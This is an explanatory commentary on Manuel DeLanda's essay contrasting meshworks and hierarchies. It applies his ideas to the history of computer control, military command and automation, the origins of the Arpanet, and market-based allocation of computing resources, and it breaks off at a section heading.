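# Manuel DeLanda's "Meshworks, Hierarchies and Interfaces"

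## The essay and its two kinds of structure

"Meshworks, Hierarchies and Interfaces" is a short essay by the philosopher Manuel DeLanda that contrasts decentralized structures, which he calls meshworks, with command structures, which he calls hierarchies. He then asks whether computer programs, the Internet and software agents (programs with some freedom to decide and act on a user's behalf) resemble meshworks or hierarchies. DeLanda favors meshworks, but he ends by warning readers not to trust them too much.

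DeLanda, born in 1952, made short films in the 1970s and early 1980s and later taught in the architecture schools of Columbia University and the Pratt Institute. His first book, *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), is about computers and military command. Most of his philosophy builds on the work of Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who wrote several books together.

The essay came out in 1998 in John Beckmann's *The Virtual Dimension*, an anthology on architecture and virtual reality from Princeton Architectural Press. It is unclear when DeLanda wrote it. Tom Tyler's *Manuel Delanda Annotated Bibliography* lists two earlier talks on interfaces, "Historical and Political Issues in Human Interface Design" at the Berne Museum of Fine Arts in 1995 and "Intelligent Computer Interfaces" at the University of Oslo in June 1997. Either could have been a first version, though Tyler doesn't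 connect them with the essay. DeLanda writes in the essay that he has developed its theory at more length elsewhere. This sounds like a reference to his 1997 book *A Thousand Years of Nonlinear History*, but he had already given a talk on the same theory in 1995, so the remark isn't enough to date the essay.

### From markets to meshworks

DeLanda starts from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who distinguished command hierarchies from markets by where control lies. In a command hierarchy, people at the top decide and their orders travel down. In a market, nobody decides for the whole, and prices bring buyers and sellers together. In *A Thousand Years of Nonlinear History* (1997), DeLanda quotes Simon on why markets work. A central planner would need to do more calculation than the largest computers could sustain, while a market leaves each decision to the people most likely to have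 the relevant information, most of it local.

DeLanda suspects that Simon's pair is a special case of something wider. Deleuze and Guattari distinguish strata from "self-consistent aggregates" (their other names for the two are trees and rhizomes), and they care less about who is in control than about what sort of elements the structure connects. Strata consist of like elements. Self-consistent aggregates connect unlike elements and leave them unlike. DeLanda gives four examples in a passage that P2P Foundation's *Hierarchies and Meshworks Are Always Mixed* reprints:

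- An army sorts people into ranks that are uniform inside, then joins the ranks by a chain of command.
- A local market connects people with different needs and different goods through prices, and nobody has to become more like anybody else.
- A species is a stratum, particularly when selection has worked on it for a long time and made its gene pool uniform.
- An ecosystem links many different plants and animals into food webs.

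A hierarchy sorts elements into uniform ranks and joins them by a chain of command. A meshwork joins unlike elements without making them uniform and has no central command. DeLanda had been using the two words for some years. *Homes: Meshwork or Hierarchy?* (1995), which began as a talk in Amsterdam in November 1994, applies them to living rooms. An apartment that a company has decorated down to the last detail is more hierarchical, while a bird's territory, which emerges from its interactions with its surroundings, is more of a meshwork.

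The 1997 book uses rocks to explain how hierarchies and meshworks form. A river carries small pebbles in suspension and rolls large ones along the bottom, which sorts them into layers of similar stones. Minerals dissolved in the water then cement each layer into sandstone. DeLanda finds the same two steps in social classes. A society ranks roles by prestige, and then law and theology make the ranking permanent. Granite, his example of a meshwork, forms as magma cools and its components crystallize at different temperatures. The crystals that form early act as containers for the later ones, so unlike crystals interlock. DeLanda lists three ingredients for meshworks: unlike elements that complement each other, something that links them locally (as money does in a market), and stable patterns that the whole produces on its own, such as the price cycles of trading towns.

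DeLanda insists that this is not a metaphor. He points out that a hurricane really is a steam motor, since it has a reservoir of heat and runs on differences in temperature. But that comparison is much closer than the one between sandstone and social class. Engineers can write down the cycle of a steam engine and check a hurricane against it, whereas a riverbed and an aristocracy share only the sequence "first sort, then fix". DeLanda admits that his diagram is simplified and keeps it for its heuristic value, which seems the right way to treat it.

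### Real markets, and why they are only viable

DeLanda reserves the word "market" for actual marketplaces, where people in a town gather every week. He excludes cases like "the market for personal computers", where middlemen serve scattered customers. His reason, which he takes from the historian Fernand Braudel, is that small-town markets are the only ones where we have a decent idea of how prices form when nobody sets them. Elsewhere, DeLanda complains, economists just assume that supply and demand come to match.

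The restriction also excludes big business. The price mechanism stops being decentralized once a wholesaler can dump or hoard enough goods to move prices, and large corporations have far more of that power than any wholesaler. For this reason, Braudel separated capitalism from the market economy, and DeLanda follows him. In *Deleuzian Interrogations* (2004), a conversation with the philosopher John Protevi and the organization theorist Torkild Thanem, DeLanda identifies capitalism with oligopolies and says he will probably drop his own terms "market" and "antimarket" because they give the impression that the distinction concerns only exchange. He says the same split exists in production, between large firms with routine labour and networks of small producers with skilled workers.

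In DeLanda's view, even a real marketplace does not allocate resources optimally, contrary to the textbook account of the invisible hand. Markets, like most decentralized structures, are merely viable, meaning that they hold together. They have no goals and grow by drift, without a plan.

DeLanda takes the idea of drift from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and illustrates it with a chemical example in which two reactions each produce a catalyst for the other. A third reaction can join the loop if it catalyzes one of the original two and is catalyzed by the other. The loop grows because the new reaction fits, not to meet an outside demand. The environment limits what can grow, since the raw materials may run out, but it doesn't prescribe what should grow. So the most one can say of a structure that grew this way is that it has survived so far, and calling it optimal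 would require specifying a purpose.

### A species has no commander

The definition of the two structures is problematic because it combines a test of where control lies with a test of whether the elements are alike, and the two can give different results. They give the same result for an army but not for a species. A species' gene pool can be very uniform, but nobody commands it, and selection sorts the genes without a plan. A species would therefore be classed with the army by its elements but with the market by how it is controlled.

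DeLanda saw this, at least in 1997. He writes that strata neither require nor exclude a chain of command, and that human bureaucracies are a special case of strata. Likewise, self-consistent aggregates neither require nor exclude growth by drift. This resolves the problem of the species, but the essay remains unclear about whether "hierarchy" implies a commander. In it, DeLanda replaces Simon's test with the wider one, then immediately uses "hierarchies and meshworks" as his preferred names for Simon's bureaucracies and markets.

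The tests can also conflict in the opposite way. In a film crew, one director commands carpenters, actors and camera operators, who keep their very different skills. DeLanda could reply that each trade is internally uniform, like a military rank, but then almost any division of labour would count as a hierarchy. It seems better to ask separately whether a system has a centre and whether it makes its members alike, since a system may impose uniformity or allow a lot of variety whether or not it has a centre.

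In his later *Assemblage Theory* (2016), DeLanda replaces the opposition between two kinds of structure with a single concept, the assemblage, a whole whose parts can detach and enter other wholes. An assemblage has two settings, which he compares to control knobs. "Territorialisation" measures how uniform the parts have become and how sharp and closed the boundaries of the whole are. "Coding" measures how far fixed rules, such as a grammar or a genetic program, determine what happens. An assemblage with both settings high is a stratum, and one with lower settings is an assemblage in Deleuze and Guattari's original sense. Strata and assemblages thus become phases of one thing, like ice and water. In his review of the book, Andrew Ball (2018) calls this DeLanda's foremost revision of Deleuze and Guattari. He also identifies its most important advantage for this discussion, which is that phases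 can turn into one another and can coexist, as the solid and the liquid do in a gel.

Neither parameter measures command, so neither captures Simon's question about who decides, which was the starting point in 1998. A species now easily counts as a stratum because its gene pool is uniform, its boundary is closed to outsiders and a genetic code governs its members. An army counts as one because of its drill and regulations.

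In *DeLanda on concepts, knobs, and phase transitions* (2016), the philosopher Daniel Little objects to the idea that concepts have knobs. He argues that a concept picks out a range of things, and that the variation belongs to those things rather than to the concept. This is easy to fix, and Little does so himself by treating the two parameters as measurements of a social group. His other doubt is harder to answer. Water changes abruptly at critical temperatures, and Little asks whether there is any evidence that a town or an organization does something similar as it becomes more uniform and more rule-bound, or whether the picture is "entirely metaphorical". Without such thresholds, there is a sliding scale but there are no phases. The 1998 essay needs only a sliding scale, though, because DeLanda already says there that the distinction between meshworks and hierarchies is purely relative.

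### Everything is a mixture

DeLanda argues that pure cases are hard to find. Even the most goal-directed organization drifts a little as it grows, and a small-town market contains some hierarchy, even if it is only a local wholesaler who manipulates prices. Simon made a similar point about whole economies. Capitalist countries consist largely of business firms, which are hierarchies that make only modest use of markets internally, while socialist states increasingly used market prices to coordinate their industries.

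DeLanda also claims that each kind of structure produces the other. When several bureaucracies, such as a government, a church and a university system, coexist with no super-bureaucracy above them, they have to adjust to each other through local and temporary links, forming a meshwork of hierarchies. Meshworks also produce hierarchies, as when local markets grow large enough to become ranked. The great fairs held in Europe since the Middle Ages had a money market at the top, a market in luxury goods below it and, several layers further down, a grain market.

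The bureaucracies are a better example than the fairs. They differ from each other and nobody commands them all, so together they meet both criteria for a meshwork. The fairs had layers, each dealing in similar goods, but DeLanda's passage doesn't show that the money traders gave orders to the grain traders or controlled their trade less directly. On this evidence, the fairs became strata in Deleuze and Guattari's sense but not command hierarchies in Simon's.

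Even if everything is a mixture, the terms "meshwork" and "hierarchy" are still useful, but only if one specifies the level being described. For example, a ministry's staff form a hierarchy, while the ministry as a whole is also one node in a meshwork through its dealings with churches and universities.

### The warning at the end

DeLanda writes that meshworks and hierarchies keep turning into one another, and that in real life we find only hybrids of the two. He concludes that it would be a mistake to treat meshworks as heroes and hierarchies as villains.

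DeLanda also argues that more variety is not always an improvement. In his example, Yugoslavia's territory became more heterogeneous after the country broke up, but this hid a growing uniformity inside each of the warring ethnic communities. He takes the theory behind this example from Magoroh Maruyama, a researcher on feedback, and presents it in the 1997 book. Variety can grow in two ways, and only the second produces a meshwork. In localization, places become more different from each other while each may stay or become uniform inside, as happened in Yugoslavia. In interweaving, each place becomes more mixed and the places come to resemble each other more.

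Even if a society managed to build real meshworks, DeLanda sees a risk, because meshworks grow by drift and may drift to places where we don't want to go. Hierarchies can at least pursue goals, and he thinks that ability is worth keeping in some institutions. The anthropologist Arturo Escobar borrowed the word "meshwork" for the anti-globalization movements. In a conference paper from 2000, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Alterglobalization Movement*, he describes them as self-organizing meshworks of very different local struggles, but finds it hard to tell whether they evolve by drift or by careful political strategy.

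This is a more sober ending than the one DeLanda gave *Homes*, where he wrote that structures of unlike elements "hold the secret for a better future". But in 1997 he admitted a bias against large centralized hierarchies, arguing that the last three hundred years had produced far too many of them, so a call for decentralization made sense. At least one critic felt that this bias outweighs the essay's warning. An undated post on the art site Rhizome, *the power structure itself may be rhizomatic*, acknowledges the last paragraph but still accuses DeLanda of "light-hearted enthusiasm" about software agents.

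DeLanda ultimately recommends experiment. There are too many possible hybrids to work out from theory alone which are good, so people have to try particular mixtures in particular settings. This follows well enough from his premises, but it also requires a standard for telling good results from bad, and he is vague about that standard. In the 1997 book, he imagines that humanity might one day agree on its values, or at least on a way of fitting partly divergent values together. Until then, an institution with a goal has to decide which experiments have failed and stop them.

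## Control in computing, from the loom to the data

DeLanda's first case is the history of computer programs, which he describes as a migration of control over a machine's work from the human body to the hardware, then to the software, then to the data and finally to the world outside the machine. The later steps matter most to him because in them a central program no longer controls its parts. He told an earlier, more military version of this history in his 1991 book.

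### Punched cards

Weaving a patterned cloth requires raising a different selection of the lengthwise threads before each pass of the shuttle. On older looms an assistant did this by pulling cords. Joseph-Marie Jacquard's loom, from the first years of the nineteenth century, used a chain of punched cards instead, one for each pass. Needles pressed against each card, and the loom lifted the threads whose needles went through holes. Solid card pushed the other needles back, and their threads stayed down.

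DeLanda argues that the cards held only the pattern. The procedures for reading a card and lifting a thread were built into the loom, so control had moved from the body into the hardware. He is right about the mechanism, but it is hard to tell data from instructions here. A hole in position 12 is both a point in the design and an instruction to lift thread 12, and in 1991 DeLanda himself had treated the cards as stored instructions. However, no card could make the loom skip ahead or repeat a row depending on what had happened so far.

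Herman Hollerith used punched cards to count people in the 1890 US census. Clerks punched one card per person, with positions for details such as age, sex and birthplace. An operator placed each card in a press, where pins dropped through the holes into cups of mercury and closed electrical circuits that advanced counters. The wiring determined what the machine counted, so a new question could require rewiring. DeLanda again places control in the hardware, which seems fair, although the operator still had to feed in every card by hand.

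### Turing's table

The next machine was imaginary. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a device with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, of which it scans one at a time. A table lists what the machine does for each combination of state and scanned symbol: what it prints or erases, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example has only four lines:

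1. In state 1, print 0, move right and enter state 2.
2. In state 2, move right and enter state 3.
3. In state 3, print 1, move right and enter state 4.
4. In state 4, move right and enter state 1.

This machine prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square after each.

DeLanda writes that Turing's machine still kept control in the hardware, in the scanning head, while the tape held only data. He adds that Turing understood the table could also go on the tape, which DeLanda sees as the seed of software.

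Control lies in the table, which determines what the scanning head reads and writes as it works on one square at a time. "Seed" is also too weak a word, because the same 1936 paper already puts the operations on the tape next to the data. Turing rewrites each line of a table as a string of letters, so that line 1 above becomes DADDCRDAA, and then replaces the letters with digits. The whole four-line machine becomes a single 47-digit number. He then describes a universal machine that reads such a description from its tape and computes whatever the described machine would have computed.

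The universal machine still needs a fixed table of its own, which makes it look up the line that applies and carry it out. Every later step in DeLanda's history keeps something like this, because some mechanism has to find and execute the next instruction, however much of the process people move into software or data.

### Subroutines

DeLanda credits Turing with inventing the subroutine in the 1950s. A subroutine is a part of a program that does one task when called and then hands control back to its caller. The credit is reasonable, but the date is too late. By the end of 1945 Turing had finished a design for the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE) at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and Carpenter and Doran (2014), in *Turing's Zeitgeist*, find that the design included a library of subroutines and a way of nesting them. Before the machine jumps to a subroutine, an operation called BURY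 puts the address where the caller should resume on top of a pile. When the subroutine finishes, UNBURY takes the top address off the pile and the machine returns to it. Because the last address in is the first one out, a subroutine can call a second one, which can call a third, and each returns to its own caller.

The 1950s date does fit the people who reinvented the idea. Carpenter and Doran name Maurice Wilkes, David Wheeler and Stanley Gill in Cambridge in 1951, and Grace Hopper in the United States in 1951–52. Turing's report was out of stock by 1948 and stayed out of view until 1972, and Carpenter and Doran can't tell how far his ideas reached other pioneers by other routes.

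Turing's 1936 paper contains a forerunner of the subroutine. He wrote "skeleton tables" for jobs that nearly all his machines need, such as finding the leftmost copy of a symbol. The table for that search has gaps for the state to enter if it succeeds and the state to enter if it fails. But skeleton tables are abbreviations that the reader expands into full lines wherever they occur, whereas a subroutine exists once and many callers share it.

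The wrong date does little harm to DeLanda's argument. His claim that hardware then became a mechanism whose main function was to be controlled by software is easier to challenge. In a passage quoted in Public Seminar's *Wendy Chun on Software and the Machine* (2015), the media theorist Wendy Chun distrusts this picture of software as a "driving layer" because it makes software look "neatly layered". The reviewer answers that code, unlike a religious fetish, really does control things. That is true, but only within the limits of the hardware. The ACE was to have eleven basic instructions, and its programs could only have ordered combinations of those.

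DeLanda sees a hierarchy in languages such as Fortran and Pascal. A master program calls a subroutine, which may call a lower one, and control returns to the caller as each task ends. Shapiro, in *Society of the Instance*, gives much the same account of Pascal and C, where the main thread temporarily passes control to reusable modules. This is a chain of command in Simon's sense, since the lower levels act only when a higher one calls them.

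### A robot meets a chair

DeLanda thinks this arrangement suited many programs but not robots, because the programmers had to foresee everything a robot might need to do. For example, a robot might have to cross a room to an open door when somebody has left a chair in the way.

In the first version, the robot has a stored map and a master program with three subroutines, PLAN, TURN and FORWARD. The master program calls PLAN, which returns a route with two straight legs. It then calls TURN and FORWARD for each leg and stops. The map doesn't show the chair. FORWARD runs the motors for the planned number of wheel turns, so the robot pushes against the chair with its wheels slipping. When the count is complete, FORWARD returns control as usual to the master program, which runs its next line and starts the second leg from the wrong place.

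A more careful programmer would make FORWARD check a bumper and report a collision, and add a line to the master program that calls a fourth subroutine, AVOID. The robot would then get around the chair. Subroutines can handle surprises, but only where the programmer has put a check. If the chair falls against the robot during TURN, the program has no check for the collision.

The second version is a production system, a program made of independent condition-action rules that can fire when a pattern appears in shared data. (Simon himself used such systems with Allen Newell to model human problem solving.) Sensors all around the robot keep writing the distances of nearby objects and the direction of the door into a shared database. There are four rules:

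1. If the robot is at the door, stop.
2. If something is within half a metre straight ahead, turn a little to the left.
3. If the robot isn't facing the door and the way toward the door is clear, turn to face the door.
4. If the way straight ahead is clear, move forward ten centimetres.

At first only rule 4 matches, and the robot advances. When the robot comes within half a metre of the chair, rule 4 stops matching and rule 2 starts, so the robot turns. Now the way ahead is clear, but the chair still blocks the way to the door, so only rule 4 matches and the robot rolls past the chair, making a detour that nobody had to write down.

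DeLanda says that in such a program the data control the process, and that if sensors supply the data, the world controls it. The example supports this as long as the data match only one rule. But once the robot has passed the chair, rules 3 and 4 both match, and the interpreter, the part of the system that compares the rules with the database, has to choose one. If it picks the lower-numbered rule, the robot turns and reaches the door. If it picks rule 4, the robot keeps going in its new direction until something else blocks it. The room and the data are the same in both cases, so the interpreter's choice determines what the robot does next.

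A designer could remove the interpreter and give each rule its own processor, wired directly to the motors. But two rules might then send opposite commands to the same wheels, and the designer would still need a way to settle the conflict. In *Programming with Agents*, an MIT thesis on programs made of many small active parts, Travers (1996) calls conflict between such parts an important issue in any system with distributed control.

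It is also doubtful whether the four rules form a meshwork. No master program controls them, but they all have the same form and read the same database in the same vocabulary. DeLanda's other test is whether the elements are alike, and by that test the rules resemble a rank in an army more than an ecosystem.

### Objects and events

DeLanda connects the dispersal of control with object-oriented programming. Yoran explains in *Applied Metaphysics* that when programmers invented this style, the dominant approach was to write a program as a list of steps that directly change its state. A language like C also keeps data apart from the functions that operate on them. Object-oriented programming combines the two in "objects", which send each other messages. In the robot, a wheel object would hold its own speed and the procedures for changing it. The rest of the program could send it the message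 "forward" without containing any details of how the motor works.

This moves the decision about how to carry out a task into the object, but not necessarily the decision about when to do it. In most object-oriented languages, a message works like a subroutine call, and the sender waits for the object to finish. A master object could send every message in the program, leaving the chain of command intact. *On Hierarchies and Networks* (2011), a technologist's blog post, similarly classes systems that communicate by request and response as hierarchical, and systems whose parts react to events as more like networks.

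Objects do fit the other half of DeLanda's definition fairly well. Different objects can respond to the same message, each in its own way, so a program can connect different parts without making them the same internally.

DeLanda's everyday example of control by events is the Macintosh, which responds to mouse movements and clicks. He thinks much of the control lies in those events. Yet a typical early Macintosh program had a main loop that fetched the next event from the system, checked its type and called the matching subroutine. Programmers often wrote these loops in Pascal, one of DeLanda's examples of a hierarchical language. His stages also overlap in time, since Simula 67, usually considered the first object-oriented language, is older than Pascal.

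Still, opening a program to events is a real change. Wegner (1997) describes a Turing machine as closed to the external world while it computes, and contrasts it with machines that interact. This description fits the machines that Turing analyzed in 1936. But Turing also mentioned "choice machines", which at certain points can't continue until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. He set them aside because he didn't need them for that paper.

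### Order, goals and stopping

When DeLanda says that data or the world control a process, "control" could mean setting the order of the steps, setting the goals, or having the power to stop the machine. His history shows a shift in what determines the order of the steps. A loom worked through its cards in the order somebody had laced them, and a master program follows its own lines and tests. The robot with four rules takes its steps in an order that depends on where the chair is. DeLanda is right that this makes a machine more responsive, though the interpreter and the rules also shape the order.

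A defender of DeLanda might reply that it makes no sense to look for one controller in a loop. The robot's turn changes what its sensors detect, which changes its next turn. Scherffig's *There Is No Interface* argues that agency in such feedback systems is distributed and can't be assigned to specific parts. But if so, agency can't be assigned to the world either.

Although control has moved toward the data, people still set the goals. The design researcher Don Norman, whose models *What is interaction?* summarizes, observes that an event in the world can trigger behaviour from the bottom up. But the event doesn't set the purpose of that behaviour. A cold room switches on the heating, but a person chose the temperature on the thermostat. Likewise, the chair affects the robot's path, but the robot heads for the door because the programmer wrote rules 1 and 3. A production system can add new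 goals to its database as it runs, such as moving the chair first, but it does so through rules that somebody gave it. None of DeLanda's examples of data-driven and event-driven programs gets its goal from the data or the world.

Control over stopping did change, though DeLanda doesn't discuss it, and it took a different route from the one he describes. A weaver could stop a hand-powered loom by ceasing to work, and Hollerith's operator could stop by not feeding in the next card. A computer program runs by itself until it reaches an instruction to stop or somebody interrupts it. The power to stop the machine therefore moved from the person whose labour kept it going to the program and whoever has access to the switch. Sensors don't change that. Rule 1 makes the robot stop at the door, but only if the interpreter ranks it above rule 4. With the opposite ranking, the robot rolls through the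 open door.

Programmers can't always predict whether a program will stop, either. Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine from a machine's description whether it will go on printing figures forever, and the same is true of whether a program will halt. Anyone who needs to be sure has to write a program simple enough that they can prove it stops, or stop it from outside with a time limit or a switch.

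## Military command, the factory and the Internet

DeLanda's second case is the Internet, which he came to through his study of the history of war. In *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), he argued that armed forces try to centralize decisions and to remove people from the sequence of decisions that a machine system carries out. Yet the US military also paid for the Internet's forerunner, the Arpanet, which had no central computer directing its traffic.

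### Advisers and executives

The narrator of the 1991 book is a robot historian who traces the ancestry of its own kind and considers humans rather unimportant. In a 1992 review reprinted in Burning Shore's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, Erik Davis quotes the robot's view of humans as "industrious insects" pollinating machines that can't yet reproduce by themselves. The narrator reflects a practical fear about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. DeLanda thought that pooling such expertise in knowledge banks could tempt armies to replace the specialists instead of advising them. In a passage quoted in Street Tech's review of the same title, he warns that expert systems could eventually acquire "executive capabilities".

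Whether a program advises or decides depends largely on its interface. Suppose an air-defence program classifies an approaching aircraft as hostile. One version shows an officer the radar track and the reasons for the classification, then waits for an order. Another fires after ten seconds unless the officer presses a button. Both may contain the same rules and make the same mistakes, but the second treats the officer's hesitation as agreement to fire.

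DeLanda's extreme case is a weapon that needs no officer. Warner (1993), in *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, a review for *Technology Review*, explains that a laser-guided bomb is only "smart" because a person chooses its target, whereas a "predatory" machine would find targets and decide whether to attack them. DeLanda's two early examples were BRAVE 3000, a drone meant to enter enemy airspace, trigger a radar signal and home in on the source, and PROWLER, an armed, unmanned tank. DeLanda admitted that perfecting such weapons would take radical breakthroughs in AI. Warner thought the drone was more likely to succeed than the tank because the hard part was perception, and guessed that engineers would succeed by narrowing the job, so that PROWLER might end up patrolling perimeters.

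Warner also complained that DeLanda never weighs the risks of robot weapons against the lives of the soldiers they would replace. That is a serious omission in a book about war. But the objection doesn't settle whether a person or the machine should decide to fire, since a remotely piloted tank protects soldiers just as well as an autonomous one.

In the 2003 interview *1000 Years of War*, DeLanda said that predatory machines had not yet arrived. As he understood it, people had remotely guided the drone that had recently killed six suspected al-Qaida members in Yemen. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) reviews a book by the sociologist Anthony King, who interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli military technology sectors and concludes that AI is not replacing humans in war. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, sees a shift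 toward what DeLanda anticipated, with operators moving from "in the loop", where they take part in each decision, to "on the loop", where the AI takes more of the responsibility. Some operators are too slow to keep up at all.

The evidence for centralization is clearer, but it doesn't quite fit the forecast. According to Marine Corps Gazette's *Decentralized Decision Making* (2021), American officers learned from two decades of live drone video and uninterrupted communications to make decisions that belong several levels below them. Decisions became more centralized, but humans still made them. An autonomous drone does the opposite, deciding far from headquarters with no human present. DeLanda could reply that headquarters approved the drone's rules in advance, so the drone is a perfectly obedient soldier. That reply works for a machine with one narrow task, but less well for one that has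 to judge situations its designers didn't foresee.

DeLanda wanted armies to let soldiers in the field, who have the latest information, make more decisions than their superiors at the Pentagon. Outside the army, he put his hopes in personal computers. A 1993 *Wired* review, archived by Elon University, reports his view that these machines worked against the military's centralizing strategy, and that hackers and visionary scientists could use them to create "escape routes". In the conclusion that Street Tech quotes, he asks experimenters to build interfaces for a "people-computer partnership" instead of choking the new technology with viruses.

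The obvious weakness of this plan is that armies can use good interfaces too. DeLanda seems to have known this, since he says the opportunity lasts only until the military works the new technology into its tactics.

### From drill to the factory floor

In *Economics, Computers and the War Machine* (1998), DeLanda traces a similar loss of control in civilian work. In the late sixteenth century Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch army, divided the loading and firing of a gun into small movements, redesigned them for efficiency and drilled his soldiers in them. The army became more effective, but each soldier lost control of his actions. About three hundred years later Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", analysed factory work in the same way.

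Arsenals link military command and the factory. French armouries in the late eighteenth century tried to make weapons with interchangeable parts, and American arsenals took the idea further in the early nineteenth. Because every part had to fit every gun, workers could no longer file a part to fit a particular gun, so military engineers replaced individual skill with fixed routines and constant monitoring.

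DeLanda's best example of military influence on computing is numerical control, in which machine tools cut parts according to stored data. He grants that the computer would have arrived without the Second World War, only later. But in the 1950s the US Air Force funded the development of numerical control. It also paid for the software, the training and even its contractors' purchases of the machines. A factory could now switch to a new part by changing the program, which gave it a flexibility that assembly lines lacked. Machinists did not benefit, because engineers in the office now decided how to cut the metal. DeLanda also mentions assembly lines, Taylorism and numerical control in the interface essay.

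The historian David Noble, whom DeLanda quotes, described an alternative to numerical control in *Forces of Production* (1984). With "record-playback", a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. The machinist therefore still did the programming. Manufacturers had working versions in the late 1940s, and Noble argues that managers passed them over partly because they wanted control of the shop floor. The example supports DeLanda's point about interfaces better than most of his own examples do, since both systems could drive the same cutting tool and differed mainly in who programmed it.

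DeLanda, following Braudel, argues that there has never been one "capitalist system" in which everything serves a single logic, and that historians should treat armies as independent actors. This is his answer to a possible Marxist objection that capitalism takes control from workers no matter who pays for the machines. He points to the American railroads. Army engineers helped build the first ones, and the companies came to resemble the army, with separate line and staff officers, written regulations and standard reports.

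Army engineers may have supplied the model for railroad hierarchies, but the resemblance to military command is weak evidence of influence, because trains on a single track need strict coordination anyway. The business historian Alfred Chandler linked one of the earliest formal railroad hierarchies to a head-on collision in Massachusetts in 1841, after which the company defined who was responsible for what.

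DeLanda contrasts these hierarchies with Silicon Valley, where engineers moved between small firms and shared what they knew. Along Route 128, near Boston, large companies kept their work and secrets in-house. Both regions suffered in the downturn of the 1980s, but Silicon Valley recovered, DeLanda thinks, because it could revive its old network of firms. He adds that the region's growth owed very little to government and military money. That claim is hard to accept because in the early 1960s the Minuteman missile and Apollo programmes bought most of the integrated circuits that American firms made. According to Davis's review, DeLanda himself has shown how the military supported the computer industry in its early years. Silicon Valley looks more like a meshwork that grew partly on a hierarchy's money, as the Arpanet did.

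### Five computers in a ring

A small network shows how the Arpanet could work without a centre. Suppose five computers, A to E, are linked in a ring. None of them has a map of the whole network. Each keeps a table that lists, for every destination, how many links away it is and which neighbour to send data through. Neighbours regularly send each other their tables.

1. A has a message for C. Its table lists C as two links away, through B.
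2. B fails. A stops receiving tables from B and deletes its routes through B.
3. E's table lists C as two links away, through D. A adds one for its own link to E and enters C as three links away, through E.
4. A sends the message to E, which passes it to D, which passes it to C.

If the other four computers were linked only to B, in a star, none of them could reach another after B failed.

Paul Baran worked on this problem at RAND, a research organization that worked largely for the US Air Force. *Ether 5 ARPANET* describes his design for a network that would divide messages into packets and send them over redundant paths. Baran expected errors, so the network would resend lost packets. Its nodes would be in the countryside, away from likely targets.

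In his 1964 reports, *On Distributed Communications*, Baran also estimated how much redundancy such a network needs. On his scale, a network with the fewest links that can connect all its nodes has a redundancy level of one, and a network with twice as many links has a level of two. Five nodes need at least four links, so the five-link ring has a level of 1.25. Baran simulated attacks on much larger networks and found that a level of about three was enough for nearly all the surviving nodes to reach each other, even after a very heavy attack. Beyond a certain amount of damage, however, the network broke up quickly.

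### What the Arpanet was for

DeLanda writes in "Meshworks, Hierarchies and Interfaces" that the Arpanet was decentralized to survive a nuclear attack, but that was the purpose of a different network, which Paul Baran designed and nobody built. The telephone company AT&T opposed the idea, and in the mid-1960s Baran advised against building it when the Pentagon wanted to assign the work to an agency with little experience of digital technology.

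The people who started the Arpanet give a different reason for it. Robert Taylor, who launched the project at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1966, had three terminals in his office, each connected to a different computer, and wanted a single terminal that could reach them all. Charles Herzfeld, then ARPA's director, said the network came out of frustration that the country had few powerful research computers and that many researchers lived far from them. Taylor also had larger hopes. *IMPs, OLIVERs, and Gateways*, a chapter on early networks, describes an optimistic 1968 article about the computer as a means of communication, which he wrote with J. C. R. Licklider, his predecessor at ARPA's computing office.

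The story about nuclear war has some basis, though. Lawrence Roberts, who managed the project, learned of Baran's reports in 1967 and consulted him. Stephen Lukasik, who became ARPA's deputy director that year and later its director, wrote in 2011 that the goal had included survivable control of American nuclear forces. Lukasik's account is compatible with Taylor's if Lukasik is explaining why the Pentagon kept funding the project and Taylor is explaining what the engineers were trying to build. The design fits Taylor's account better. The early Arpanet had far fewer links than Baran recommended, and a control centre in Massachusetts monitored its nodes and could reload their software.

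DeLanda's more important point, that a hierarchy produced a meshwork, still holds after the correction. It is in one respect stronger, because a meshwork has to connect unlike elements, and a network built only to survive bombs could have consisted of identical machines. Resource sharing required connecting the computers that universities already had, which came from different manufacturers and couldn't exchange data directly. ARPA gave each site a small extra computer, the Interface Message Processor. These processors were all alike and handled the traffic, so the big computers could stay different.

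The hierarchy also used its authority to get the network started. Some universities didn't want to share their computers, but ARPA could insist because it paid for many of the machines. Dreamflesh's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* reports that DeLanda had already described a similar contradiction in 1991, arguing that centralized control systems were developing technologies that need decentralized control.

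### Auctions for processor time

DeLanda limits his claim about the Internet's decentralization to the routing of messages. Computers, he writes, still allocate processor time and memory hierarchically. Each machine's operating system decides which program runs for the next few milliseconds and how much memory it gets, and the programs have no way to bargain with each other over either.

This makes the Internet a good example of the mixtures of meshwork and hierarchy that DeLanda describes elsewhere. Each operating system controls only its own machine.

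As an alternative inside the machine, DeLanda cites Mark Miller and Eric Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988), which proposes "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs buy what they need. Each program has some money and can earn more by doing work for other programs. The processor goes to the highest bidder. Bids can start low and rise at a fixed rate, so an urgent task runs quickly, a less urgent one waits until processor time is cheap, and neither waits forever. Programs also pay rent for memory, and those that no longer earn enough lose their space. The argument for this system is the same one Simon gives for markets, that nobody at the centre knows how urgent each task is.

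A market in memory and processor time still needs some hierarchy. Something has to run the auctions and stop programs from taking memory they haven't paid for. The money comes from users, so the richest user's programs can outbid everyone else's. The auctions also use some of the processor time they allocate.

The closest large-scale trial began in 2009, when Amazon started selling spare computing capacity to customers who bid for it. Israeli computer scientists who studied the price records in 2011 concluded that Amazon's own algorithm probably set most of the prices. Because Amazon was also the only seller, DeLanda would be unlikely to call this a market.

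### Standards as a form of control

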